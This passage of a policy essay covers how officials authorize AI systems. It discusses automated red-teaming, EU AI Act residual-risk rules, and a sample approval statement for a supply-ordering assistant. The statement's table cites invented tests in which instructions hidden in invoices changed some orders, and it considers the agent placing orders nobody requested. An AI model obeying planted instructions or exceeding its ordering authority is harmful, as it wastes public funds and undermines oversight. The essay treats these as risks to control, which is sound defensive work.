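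Carroll wants AI agents to attack each system continuously throughout its life. Once a system met a short list of critical controls, officials would stop treating the hundreds of others as a checklist. Programs would pay for the attacks through a fixed percentage of their budgets or a separate line in their cost estimates. She rates this proposal as hard to carry out and acknowledges that staff may trust the automated results too much. In response, she proposes retraining compliance staff to audit the attacking agents.

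Carroll's attackers would look for security weaknesses, so they wouldn't notice a misquoted regulation. An agency could extend the idea by having a second program ask the assistant test questions every night. But if both ran on the same model, they might make the same mistakes, so a person would still have to grade a sample of the answers.

Carroll suggests publishing the critical controls alongside the list of officials' delegated powers, and considers this easy to do. Program managers could put the controls into a contract before a company starts work, and would be more likely to find an official who understands the technology. The list could also help a program find the official who requires the least. Agencies could discourage that by recording refusals and the reasons for them where other officials can see them.

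### What Europe asks of the provider

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider judges whether residual risk is acceptable. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". It must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards for those it can't eliminate, and give the organizations that use the system information and, where appropriate, training. VDE, a German technology association, explains that the provider may not put the system on the market if it finds the overall risk unacceptable. If the risk is acceptable, the provider describes the remaining risk in the instructions for use.

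The provider can retrain the model and usually knows the most about how it fails, so it has more authority over the risk and better information than an official. But it also has a strong reason to find the risk acceptable, because it wants to sell the product. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, objected that the drafts would by default let providers certify themselves, even though deciding what is acceptable involves values as well as engineering. They wanted regulators and affected people to have a say. They also reported that when the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks without regard to cost, some consultants told clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. The official file then no longer showed the real reasons for a decision.

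Article 9 also limits the provider's judgment to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A provider can warn that people must check the output, but it can't give an agency more clerks to do the checking. The Act also doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so a European version of the logistics assistant would fall outside it.

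There is no practical experience with Article 9 yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Its most useful idea for US officials is judging the residual risk from each hazard. If vendors had to list those risks, an official could see what the developer had considered and concentrate on the risks that come from the agency's own use.

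### A redrafted acceptance statement

Suppose the logistics command is ready to let its assistant order spare parts. An official could combine several of these proposals in one short statement. The test results and limits below are invented.

> The authorizing official approves the supply assistant for three uses: answering staff questions about supply regulations, summarizing maintenance reports for the user's own unit, and ordering spare parts from approved suppliers. The approval covers only the model version, instructions and permissions recorded in the security plan, and it ends after 90 days. The chief of supply policy signs for the risk of wrong answers, and the authorizing official signs for the other risks.

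| Risk | Evidence | Limits | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about regulations | 12 wrong in 600 questions sampled from staff; the true rate could be 3.2%, or about six wrong answers a day | Under 5%, with a new 600-question test every month | Accept |
| Wrong answers about hazardous cargo | None wrong in 30 questions; the true rate could still be almost 10% | A filter sends these questions to a specialist | Decline |
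| Hidden instructions in invoices | 4 of 100 planted instructions changed an order; the ordering system blocked all 300 attempts to exceed its limits | $2,000 an order and $10,000 a day, enforced outside the model | Accept losses within these limits |
| Orders that nobody requested | No reliable estimate of how often the agent would try; clerks caught all 60 bad orders that a supervisor planted, but could still miss 5% | The same limits; ordering stops until a clerk has reviewed the previous day's orders | Accept losses within these limits |
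| Employees misusing the assistant | Testers found no way to open another unit's reports | Someone outside the command reads a sample of prompts each week | Accept |
| Running code or using the internet | No tests on this system | Engineers have removed both abilities | Decline |
| Many systems failing together because they share this model | The official doesn't know which other systems use it | Refer to the senior risk official | Decline to judge alone |

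> The agent must stop ordering, and the official must decide again, if anyone replaces the model, gives it a new tool or puts it to a new use. The same applies if a monthly test finds more than 20 wrong answers or an order gets past a limit. The command must tell the official within one day if the developer reports that this model has exceeded its instructions anywhere else. Anyone who finds a risk that this statement doesn't name must report it to the official.

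The monthly limit is 20 wrong answers in 600 because the true error rate could then be as high as about 4.8 percent, which is still below 5. The hazardous cargo row shows why one average isn't enough, since a perfect score on 30 questions is weak evidence of a low error rate. The filter needs its own test too, because it will miss some questions about dangerous goods.

Under Srivastava's rules, the official may say that nobody knows how often the agent would place unrequested orders, but may not leave the entry blank, because readers might take a blank for zero. The agent could spend $30,000 over a three-day weekend if nobody checked its orders, so the statement requires the agent to stop ordering until someone has checked them.

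To decline a risk, the official has to change what the system can do. If the official wrote that the command "does not accept" errors about hazardous cargo but left the assistant answering questions about it, staff would face the same danger. For the same reason, the statement doesn't disclaim risks that nobody has thought of, and NIST would still hold the official accountable for operating the system.

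The rule on replacing the model conflicts with the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models, but the delay could be short. The command could run the 600 questions and the attack tests on the new model while staff kept using the old one. The official's freedom to refuse is harder to protect, because leaders who want the new model immediately could still overrule the official, and the statement would only put that decision on record.

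### More paper without more understanding?

Critics could reasonably reply that the authorization process already has too many conditions. Carroll argues that it produces "compliance theater" because few assessors understand all of the technology, the threats, the mission and the paperwork. She notes that reformatting documents for another official takes engineers' time away from real security problems. The statement's monthly accuracy test would take 360 hours a year to mark. For 30 similar systems that is 10,800 hours, or the work of more than five full-time employees, not counting the time to read the prompts or review the orders.

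Staff could also fill in the table without learning from it, for example by reusing easy questions or copying last month's results. Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy all his rules and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Nobody has yet tested the seven claims about R-BED that he says need testing, including that teams can keep the records at an acceptable cost and that the rules block bad decisions without blocking many good ones.

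Delay can also cause harm. If the assistant misstates regulations less often than the staff it helps, each month of extra testing leads to more wrong shipments, which may leave units unable to use their vehicles while they wait for parts.

These are strong reasons not to impose every condition on every system. A tool that drafts meeting notes needs a clear list of permissions and little else. The reasons are weaker for an agent that spends money, especially if the agency cuts other work in exchange. Carroll's proposal to stop working through the less important security controls as a checklist would free some of the hours that accuracy tests need. An agency could also drop any condition if even the worst result would not lead the official to act.

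An agency could test at little expense whether the new statement improves understanding. It could give one group of officials the ordinary package for a system and another group the short statement, then ask both how often the model is wrong, what the worst likely loss is and what would make them withdraw approval. If both groups gave equally poor answers, the critics would be right that the statement only adds paperwork.
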